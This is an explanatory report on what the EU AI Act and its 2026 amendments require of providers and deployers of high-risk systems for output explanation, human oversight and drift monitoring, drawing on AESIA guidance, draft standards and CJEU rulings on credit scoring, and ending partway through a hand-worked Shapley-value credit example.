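# Explanation Tools and Drift Monitoring for Human Oversight under the EU AI Act

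## What the AI Act requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, puts light duties or none on most AI systems, and reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or serve as a safety component of a medical device. After a high-risk system is sold, people must be able to oversee it while it is in use, and its provider must keep checking that it complies.

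Meeting both demands takes technical work. Someone who cannot tell why a system refused a loan has little basis for disagreeing with it, so oversight needs tools that explain outputs. An accurate model may be inaccurate two years later because customers or prices have changed, so continued compliance needs monitoring that detects such changes. The Act sets the required results and lets the organisations it binds choose their methods. In July 2026 an amending law commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the duties without rewriting them.

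### Who the Act binds

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses, including recruitment, education, law enforcement, migration, the administration of justice and access to essential services such as credit. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I when it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements.

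Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, so a model that scores individual borrowers stays high-risk.

Article 3 defines the provider and the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the article with the changes. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software house sells a credit model to a bank, the software house is the provider and the bank is the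 deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and, where needed, disregard, override or stop it. The Act has no single word for this person, but Article 26(2) obliges deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Much of the practical difficulty comes from this split between provider and deployer. The provider knows the model but sees little of its daily use, while the deployer has data on applicants, decisions and eventually defaults but usually cannot inspect the model. The provider therefore needs to supply explanations to the overseer, and the deployer needs to send performance data back to the provider.

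### Explanation and drift

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Article 3 of the Act does not define the term, so the working terms come from computer science. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. If an applicant's score differs from the average by 40 points, for example, it might attribute 25 of them to missed payments and 15 to a short employment record. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one fewer payment. Either kind can be plausible but wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed.

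Drift is a change, after a model is trained, in the inputs it receives or in the relation between those inputs and the true outcome. If X is the inputs and Y is the true outcome, the training data are a sample from the joint distribution P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can later change. Data drift is a change in P(X), as when a bank's new app brings in younger applicants. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), as when interest rates rise and a borrower with the same income and debts becomes more likely to default. Performance degradation is a fall in measured accuracy, or in another declared measure, after release. Data drift does not always cause degradation, since younger applicants may be just as easy to score as older ones. Concept drift can ruin a model's accuracy without any visible change in the inputs.

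### The duties behind explanation

Article 13 governs what the provider tells the deployer. The goal, set in paragraph 1, is a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Paragraph 3 lists the contents of the instructions for use. Three of its entries concern explanation, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*. Point (b)(iv) covers, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Point (b)(vii) covers, also where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output. Point (d) covers the human oversight measures, including technical measures that make the output easier to interpret.

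Article 14 concerns the overseer directly. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. It can build the measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

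- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
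- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Only point (c) mentions tools. Point (a) requires knowledge of the system as a whole, such as where it tends to fail, which an explanation of one decision does not supply. An explanation ought to be most useful for point (d), since an overseer who overrides a score needs some reason to think it wrong. Point (b) limits how the others can be met, because a tool that led overseers to accept every output would work against it.

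Neither article names a specific explanation method, such as SHAP (the best-known technique for computing feature attributions) or counterfactual explanations, or any measure of faithfulness. A provider could use one of these, several or none, and the legal test would still be whether the overseer can interpret the output correctly and act on that interpretation.

### How much explainability this implies

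The answer matters most to a provider whose best model is a black box, meaning one too complex for a person to follow from input to output. The text can be read in two ways.

On the demanding reading, that provider owes overseers a tool for explaining individual outputs. Nobody can interpret a refusal correctly without knowing what caused it, and Article 13(3)(d) seems to presuppose that technical measures for interpretation exist. On the modest reading, good documentation and trained staff are enough. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) is qualified by "where applicable", so the provider of a system that cannot explain its outputs has nothing to describe, and Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example.

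The disagreement is over the meaning of "where applicable" and "available". "Where applicable" could mean "where the system has such a capability" or "where the system's use calls for one". A hospital that buys an opaque diagnostic tool gets nothing under the first reading and may get a good deal under the second. "Available" could refer to the tools that come with the system or to whatever the state of the art offers. Neither the text nor engineering guidance settles these questions. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches explainability techniques to Article 13(1) and to all three entries in Article 13(3), but it presents its engineering practices as ones that can help a provider comply, not as requirements.

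The modest reading fits the wording on tools better. But a provider that ships a black box with no explanation tool must still enable overseers to interpret its outputs correctly, perhaps with well-calibrated probabilities, error rates for different groups and a clear account of where the model fails. Supplying a SHAP chart with every decision does not prove that the provider has done this, because overseers may misread the chart. Whichever reading prevails, deployers have a further reason to ask for explanation tools, because Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them.

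### The duties behind monitoring

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*). The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy for all systems and does not specify how large a fall counts as a breach. If a provider declares 91% accuracy and the current figure is 86%, the article gives grounds for concern but does not settle whether the provider has breached it. Paragraph 2 leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's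 provisions on robustness.

Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A clear example is a lender's model that retrains only on the applicants it approved.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life and includes evaluating new risks using post-market monitoring data. Article 12 requires the AI system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These records help identify situations that may present a risk or amount to a substantial modification, and they support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

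Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. The quality of the deployer's monitoring depends heavily on what the provider wrote under Article 13, because the deployer needs to know the expected input data and accuracy to compare its own figures with them. If the instructions are vague on both, the monitoring duty has little content. Banks can meet this duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

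The central provision, the European Commission's *Article 72*, covers how providers monitor systems already in use (post-market monitoring). The provider's monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Because collection must be active, providers cannot simply wait for complaints. One purpose of the monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to let providers take corrective action in good time.

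The data must also allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14 as well as Article 15. A provider that tracks only accuracy therefore covers only part of the duty. Continuous compliance also depends on whether overseers can still interpret the outputs correctly two years and several staff changes later, which drift tests don't measure.

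As with explanation, providers can choose their own technique, because Article 72 does not prescribe a statistical test or a schedule for running one. A provider that learns the true outcomes within days might measure accuracy directly and use input comparisons as a supplement, while one that waits two years to see which borrowers default will depend on indirect signals. Either approach can satisfy the article if it produces the evidence that the evaluation needs.

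Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made one change here, to Article 72(3). The original paragraph required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding measure, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of its elements, by 2 February 2026. The amended paragraph instead requires guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The plan is still compulsory and still part of the technical documentation. In recital 41, the European Union describes the template as voluntary and justifies the change by the flexibility it gives providers to tailor monitoring to their organisation. However, a provider can no longer rely on a binding list of elements to show that its plan is complete, and an authority cannot cite such a list when it finds a plan inadequate.

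### The dates

Parliament adopted the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The two institutions signed it on 8 July and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication. Secondary accounts differ partly because they refer to different steps in this sequence.

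| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that may limit some duties for Annex I systems |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and template on the monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for Annex I systems |
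| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to recital 40, the European Union postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 because standards and guidance were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities, and keeping that date would have raised costs without good cause.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is there, so a provider can keep selling identical units after the date. This exemption is awkward for drift monitoring because the standard case of drift is a model that stays the same while the world around it changes. If such a model was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will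 not oblige anyone to monitor it unless it is intended for use by a public authority.

For Annex I systems, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duties on explanation, oversight and logging, where a product law already gives equivalent protection. It cannot use this power to limit Articles 26 and 72. Machinery has moved to a separate part of Annex I, so corresponding requirements will apply to it through the machinery regulation, also by 2 August 2028.

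### A gap in Article 113

Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The amended point (c) defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. It does not defer Article 72, Article 73 on reporting serious incidents or Article 86, all of which are in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty to monitor under Article 72 has therefore applied since August 2026, more than a year before the requirements whose fulfilment it is meant to check. For Annex I systems, the amendment brought that duty forward, because the original point (c) had deferred Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations until 2 August 2027.

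Reading the text literally, the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* that Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers of systems under Annex I, Section A from 2 August 2026.

The Commission reads the gap differently. Its slides for a Council working group on 15 December 2025, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), use Article 86 as the example. In its view, no system counts as high-risk while Section 1 of Chapter III does not apply, because Article 6 does not apply either. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but they have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. The slides concern the proposal, under which a Commission decision could have started the high-risk rules early. The final law sets fixed dates instead, but the gap is the same. The Commission's later summary, *Timeline for the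 Implementation of the EU AI Act*, is consistent with this view. It lists rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy as enforceable from August 2026, but no high-risk duties.

The Commission has the better argument. A provider cannot evaluate continuous compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and the requirement for technical documentation, which must contain the monitoring plan, is also deferred. Article 111(2) supports the Commission's reading too, because it exempts systems already on the market from the whole regulation, not only Chapter III. However, the Commission's slides are not binding, and only the Court of Justice could give a binding answer. The practical effect is probably modest. Makers of medical devices, for example, already run post-market surveillance under their own product law, and Article 72(4) lets them build the AI Act's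 elements into it.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act names no methods, so much of the technical detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this presumption of conformity with evidence. Standards remain voluntary, as the European Commission reminded the member states. A provider may comply by other means, but must then show without the presumption that its system meets the requirements.

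CEN and CENELEC have published one relevant standard, EN 18286 on quality management. It creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. Quality management under Article 17 includes procedures for post-market monitoring, so EN 18286 is relevant to how providers organise monitoring. The draft standards closest to the technical questions, on logging, human oversight and risk management, are unfinished.

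Such delays were a main reason for the amendment. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists delays in publishing standards and in designating national authorities. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the new dates give the standards committee time to publish. If the committee misses those dates, the high-risk rules will still apply. The Commission has said it is preparing interim guidelines for that case.

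One criticism of the delay is that it moved the deadlines without changing the substance. A provider who found "appropriate level of accuracy" too vague to build on in 2026 will face the same wording in December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum also observes, though not as a complaint, that the Act's core obligations "were not touched". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes the opposite criticism. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticizes the amendments as substantive deregulation presented as simplification, citing among other things weaker transparency for systems that leave the high-risk class through Article 6(3).

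The former description is more accurate for explanation and monitoring. Articles 13 and 14 kept their wording, and Article 72 changed only in its third paragraph. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to support the development of AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, although the separate duty to choose competent overseers remains. How much the delay helps depends on what guidance arrives in the meantime. If the Commission takes until its deadline to issue the monitoring guidance, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to work with it, and they will have to choose their explanation methods and drift tests well before then.

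## Deciding who needs which explanation

The right form of explanation depends on the decision its reader has to make. Suppose a bank's credit model recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer who oversees the model must accept or override the recommendation. The bank's data team wants to know whether a fault caused the recommendation. The applicant wants to understand the refusal and may want to contest it. Months later, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, may check whether the model complies with the law.

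| Reader | Question | Suitable form of explanation | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Should this output stand? | The few inputs that mattered most, the error rate for similar cases, a warning if the case is unusual | Seconds to minutes |
| Technical monitor | Is something wrong, and where? | Attributions summed over many cases, errors by group, full records of single cases | Hours to days |
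| Affected person | Why this decision, and what can I correct or contest? | A short plain text with the data used, their effect and a counterfactual | One month for the reply, minutes to read it |
| Authority | Does the system comply? | Technical documentation, test results, logs, protected details on request | Weeks or months |

The times are working estimates, except for the one month, which is the normal limit for answering a request under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

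The loan officer needs reasons to doubt the model's decision. If an attribution assigns most of a refusal to a short employment record, and the file shows that the applicant has just qualified as a doctor, she has a reason to override the refusal, one the model could not take into account. A counterfactual helps her less. It might show that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €150 more a month. She would then know that the case is close to the threshold, but not whether the refusal is right.

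The applicant can do more with the counterfactual, since it gives her something to aim for. She also needs to know which data the bank used, because she may be the only person who can see that one of the listed debts was paid off last year. Error rates matter a great deal to the officer but are of little use to the applicant. The data team rarely learns much from one case, but it should check the data feed if the weight of postcode doubles across thousands of cases within a month.

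An authority asks about the system as a whole. Even many good explanations of single decisions would not answer its question, since each could be true of a model that is wrong too often. Under Article 79, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting, withdrawing or recalling it, which is too short to build explanation tools from nothing. Missing technical documentation is itself a breach under Article 83.

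### AESIA's advice

The most detailed official advice on this matching comes from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which prepared its non-binding guides with companies in a Spanish pilot scheme. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) points to three measures for meeting the duty in Article 14(4)(c) to enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly: go from the general to the particular, adapt the language, and use counterfactuals. AESIA's *Transparency guideline* explains each measure using two invented systems, one that decides on aid for families at risk of social exclusion and one that controls an insulin pump.

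To go from the general to the particular, the provider explains a system at three levels: the overall criteria, the decisions for a group of similar cases, and a single decision. Providers could easily skip the middle level, because attribution and counterfactual tools usually work on one case at a time, but it may be the level overseers can use best. In one of the agency's examples, managers notice that the amount proposed for a family is inconsistent with what similar families received, and they raise this with the provider. They don't need to know anything about the model's internals to do this. However, decisions can be consistent and still wrong. If the model underrates every single-parent family by the same amount, comparing those families with each other won't reveal the error.

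The order is better for learning than for use. An overseer with two minutes per case should learn the overall criteria in training, so that the screen can show the case first.

Adapting the language means writing different versions for different readers. In the aid example, managers receive plain-language information on whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions have been and how evenly it treats similar families. Technicians receive the same information in technical terms. Families learn why they received one amount and not another, or why the system turned them down. All versions should come from the same computation, because a letter generated from a separate template can stop matching what the model did.

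The guideline recommends counterfactuals especially for the people a decision affects. A family that the system refuses should learn what would make it qualify. In the example, the family might truthfully add a dependent relative whom the system had detected but the application left out, and it could do so immediately. A counterfactual in which the parents were five years younger might describe the model equally well but be useless to them.

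AESIA also recommends that explanations leave out information that would confuse readers, help attackers or reveal private data. For instance, a refusal letter should not set out the whole household's finances, because one member may not have shared theirs with the others.

### Oversight categories in the draft standard

How much time the overseer has depends on how the deployer organises oversight. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on this, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025 AESIA's guide still listed human oversight as one of three subjects in part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency. By August 2026 it had a part of its own, whose contents page is public in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body. Clause 5.3 has headings for three categories of measures:

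- Retrospective review measures (5.3.2)
- Alert-triggered intervention measures (5.3.3)
- Continuous monitoring measures (5.3.4)

The contents page contains no requirements, and a later draft may change its headings. We can still use the ordinary meaning of the names to think about explanations.

Someone reviewing past decisions has time, but needs an explanation of the decision as the system made it. If the provider has updated the model since, an explanation computed today describes a different model, so the deployer must keep the inputs, the output and the model version.

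Someone responding to an alert has no context, so the explanation has to start with the alert. In one of AESIA's examples, an alarm alerts a doctor that the pump's next dose is unusual even though the patient's blood values are similar to earlier ones. She needs to know which other input changed. A ranking of all the inputs by importance might not show her this, because it may well put blood sugar first, as it would for every dose.

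An overseer who monitors a system continuously has no time to read an explanation of each output. They need summary statistics, such as refusal rates and the share of unusual cases, and the option to open a single case.

Three other headings concern time and workload: "Reaction timeframe" (5.2.2), "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" (5.2.4) and "Overload and conflict" (5.2.5). All three come under the integration of oversight with risk management. Clause 5.6.1 is headed "Output interpretation support for designated persons", and training material has a separate heading.

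Clause 5.3 has no separate heading for prior approval, in which an output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) notes that the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI included this arrangement among its examples. Banks often work this way. The nearest heading is 5.8.1, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which concerns remote biometric identification. Whichever category the final standard puts it in, prior approval demands a lot from an explanation tool, because the officer needs a readable explanation for every case and has other cases waiting.

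### A readable model or added explanations

A provider first has to decide whether it needs an explanation tool. It can build a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a points table, or it can build a complex model and add explanations afterwards.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an added explanation is in effect a second model that approximates the first. If the two always agreed, nobody would need the first. An explanation that agrees with the first model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which those are.

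Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of earlier convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A list of a few rules on age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs as well.

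Simple kinds of model are not always readable. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with hundreds of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. A provider therefore cannot call a model readable merely because it is a decision tree, since a loan officer will need help to follow a tree with 400 branches.

Alex John London raises a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work, and London argues that well-tested accuracy should likewise count for more than explainability. This is a good argument about whether to use a system, but it is a weaker answer to Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret and override individual outputs. A trial reports an average across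 patients, which doesn't show whether the output for a particular patient is right.

Rudin's argument about approximation is strongest against methods that fit a simple stand-in to a complex model. AESIA describes such stand-ins as a possible but incomplete way to make a black box transparent. The argument does not apply to every added explanation. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. If the output flips, the counterfactual is true, though many others may be true as well.

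On tabular data, meaning rows and columns such as loan files, the evidence since 2019 mostly favours Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

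score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years employed) + …

An overseer can look at each curve, and each input's contribution to a score is exact because it is one of the terms added to produce that score. However, the finding of "no strict trade-off" comes from a collection of datasets, so a provider still has to make the comparison on its own data.

Images are harder to explain because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then grade the joint from those concepts alone. Their accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. But the method needs training images labelled with the concepts. A radiologist can correct a wrong concept and watch the grade change, but she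 cannot see why the network found a bone spur, so added explanations remain hard to avoid for images.

AESIA largely assumes the accuracy trade-off exists, but its practical advice is close to Rudin's. It recommends the simplest model that meets the objective, and it chooses decision trees and linear regression over neural networks for both of its invented systems. It also proposes that deployers document the simpler alternatives and what they would lose by choosing them. This record would be useful to an authority because it shows that someone made the comparison.

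For tabular data, it makes sense to build the readable model first and adopt a complex one only if its benefits justify it. If a bank handles 10,000 applications a year and the complex model is half a percentage point more accurate, it makes about 50 fewer wrong recommendations. Whether that justifies the loss of readability depends on how many wrong recommendations officers would have caught with the readable model, which the bank can only find out by testing.

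### Article 86 and the GDPR

Unlike the other readers, affected persons have a legal right to an explanation, under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the personal data, must provide this information.

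| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, except critical infrastructure | At least those based solely on automated processing |
| Effect required | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | Legal or similarly significant |
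| Who must explain | The deployer | The controller |
| What to explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic involved, the significance and the expected consequences |

Article 86 covers the ordinary case in which a person decides with the help of a system. An attribution chart would not be enough in that case, because the main elements of a loan decision include whatever the loan officer contributed. The deployer also needs a record of whether she followed the score and what else she considered.

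The right to an explanation has considerable limits. The article does not cover systems that are high-risk only as products under Annex I, so a patient whose insulin pump is high-risk only as a medical device has no right to an explanation under it. EU or national law can make exceptions. Under paragraph 3, the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR takes precedence where the two overlap. On the Commission's reading of the dates, nobody can use the right before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

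A person who gets no answer can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not require it to obtain the explanation for the person. The deployer must explain a system it often cannot inspect, so it depends on the provider. The purchase contract should specify what the provider will supply.

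### SCHUFA

The GDPR right seems narrower, because it centres on decisions based solely on automated processing (Article 22). In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much harder for lenders to avoid this right by adding a human signature, in case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay, and banks used this figure to decide on loans. According to the referring German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the figure was low. SCHUFA maintained that the banks made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the figure is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not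 give one because it generally lacked the information.

The ruling concerned two separate companies. The Court did not decide whether the same holds when one bank calculates the score and its own officer signs the refusal, but its reasoning suggests that it does. A deployer whose officers follow the score in 99% of cases would be unwise to assume that their involvement takes its decisions outside Article 22. It should at least record how often they override the score. A low override rate is ambiguous, because the model may be right most of the time, but a deployer with no record has little evidence to offer a court.

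### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Case C-203/22 dealt with what a good explanation contains. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information she received, including a score, suggested her credit standing was very good.

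An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the woman who had been scored should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

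By contrast, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognised a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The complexity of a model does not excuse the controller from explaining the decision.

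The CJEU added that, for credit scoring of this kind, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals and agrees with AESIA's advice. But providing a counterfactual does not guarantee compliance, because the Court left the finding to the national court and a counterfactual alone may not tell the person which data the controller used.

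The words "actually applied" may matter most for the choice of tools. The agency's explanation was easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that lost the customer her contract. The Court required the agency to explain how its actual profiling had produced the result. A controller that sends out plausible but unfaithful explanations therefore risks breaching the GDPR. The Court did not specify how closely an approximate explanation must match the actual profiling.

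The agency had argued that trade secrets exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. The Court held that a controller who considers information protected, either as a trade secret or as other people's personal data, must hand it to the supervisory authority or the competent court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states cannot settle the question in advance, so the Court ruled out national provisions, like the Austrian one, that as a rule deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

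A controller should therefore be able to produce a short version of an explanation for the person and a full version for the authority. If the formula belongs to a software supplier, the contract should allow the full version to reach the authority.

### Pending cases and amendments

Two Bulgarian references to the CJEU concern Article 86 itself. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a court in Sofia asks whether a mobile phone customer may learn which elements and parameters an operator used to generate invoices automatically. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the questions also cover whether a court can order the trader to hand over source code and whether the customer can demand human review.

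The other reference concerns an expert's report, prepared with automated software, in a dispute between two insurers. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, one of the ten questions is whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations. If so, the commentary argues, proprietary software becomes almost unusable in court. If not, explainability may extend only as far as the software licence allows. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a compromise in which the parties receive an intelligible account and the judge receives the protected details.

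Both cases may end without an answer. Smith (2026) reported in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that they were still undecided in May 2026, and thought neither could yet succeed on Article 86. Neither case obviously fits the article anyway. Annex III does not clearly include phone invoices, and its entry on the administration of justice covers systems for judicial authorities, not expert witnesses.

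An Austrian case, C-568/25, will test how far SCHUFA reaches under the GDPR. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the question is whether an online shop makes an automated decision when it withholds options such as payment in instalments because of a credit rating. A judgment of 19 March 2026 in C-526/24 concerns allegedly excessive requests for access rather than the content of an explanation, and is recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Advocate General Szpunar delivered opinion in Case C-526/24*.

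The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position on amending it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they were about to negotiate with Parliament. A provider designing explanations now for use after December 2027 should check the final wording of Articles 15 and 22 before finalizing its templates.

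## Explaining a single prediction, with a worked credit example

The law does not prescribe a method of explanation, so the builder has to choose one. Four methods are commonly used for trained predictive models. Shapley values and local surrogate models give feature attributions. Counterfactual search finds changes to the inputs that would reverse a decision, and saliency maps mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. The example below uses an invented credit model with only two inputs, so it can be calculated by hand.

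The lender's model predicts the probability of default from debt and length of employment:

| | Short employment | Long employment |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Low debt | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The lender refuses a loan when the model's prediction is above 0.25. The applicant has high debt and short employment, so the model predicts 0.34 for her and recommends refusal. An attribution compares her prediction with the average for a set of other cases, called the background data. If all four combinations of debt and employment are equally common there, the average is (0.34 + 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.185. Her prediction is 0.155 higher, and the attribution divides this difference between debt and employment.

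### Shapley values

The division is awkward because the two inputs interact. High debt adds 0.20 to the prediction for someone with short employment (0.34 − 0.14) but only 0.14 for someone with long employment (0.20 − 0.06). In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for games, where a team has to share its winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his solution to predictive models and called the result SHAP. The idea is to reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the prediction, and average over every possible order:

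φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S ⊆ F without i

- φᵢ is the attribution for input i.
- F is the set of all inputs, and |F| is their number, here 2.
- S is any set of inputs already revealed before i, including the empty set, and |S| is its size.
- v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the background data.
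- The second bracket is the change in that average when i joins S.
- The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The sign ! means a factorial, so 3! = 3 · 2 · 1, and 0! = 1.

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, so each order has a weight of 1/2. With nothing revealed, v is 0.185. With only her high debt revealed, v is (0.34 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.27. With only her short employment revealed, v is (0.34 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.24. With both revealed, v is 0.34.

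| Order | Debt adds | Employment adds |
|---|---|---|
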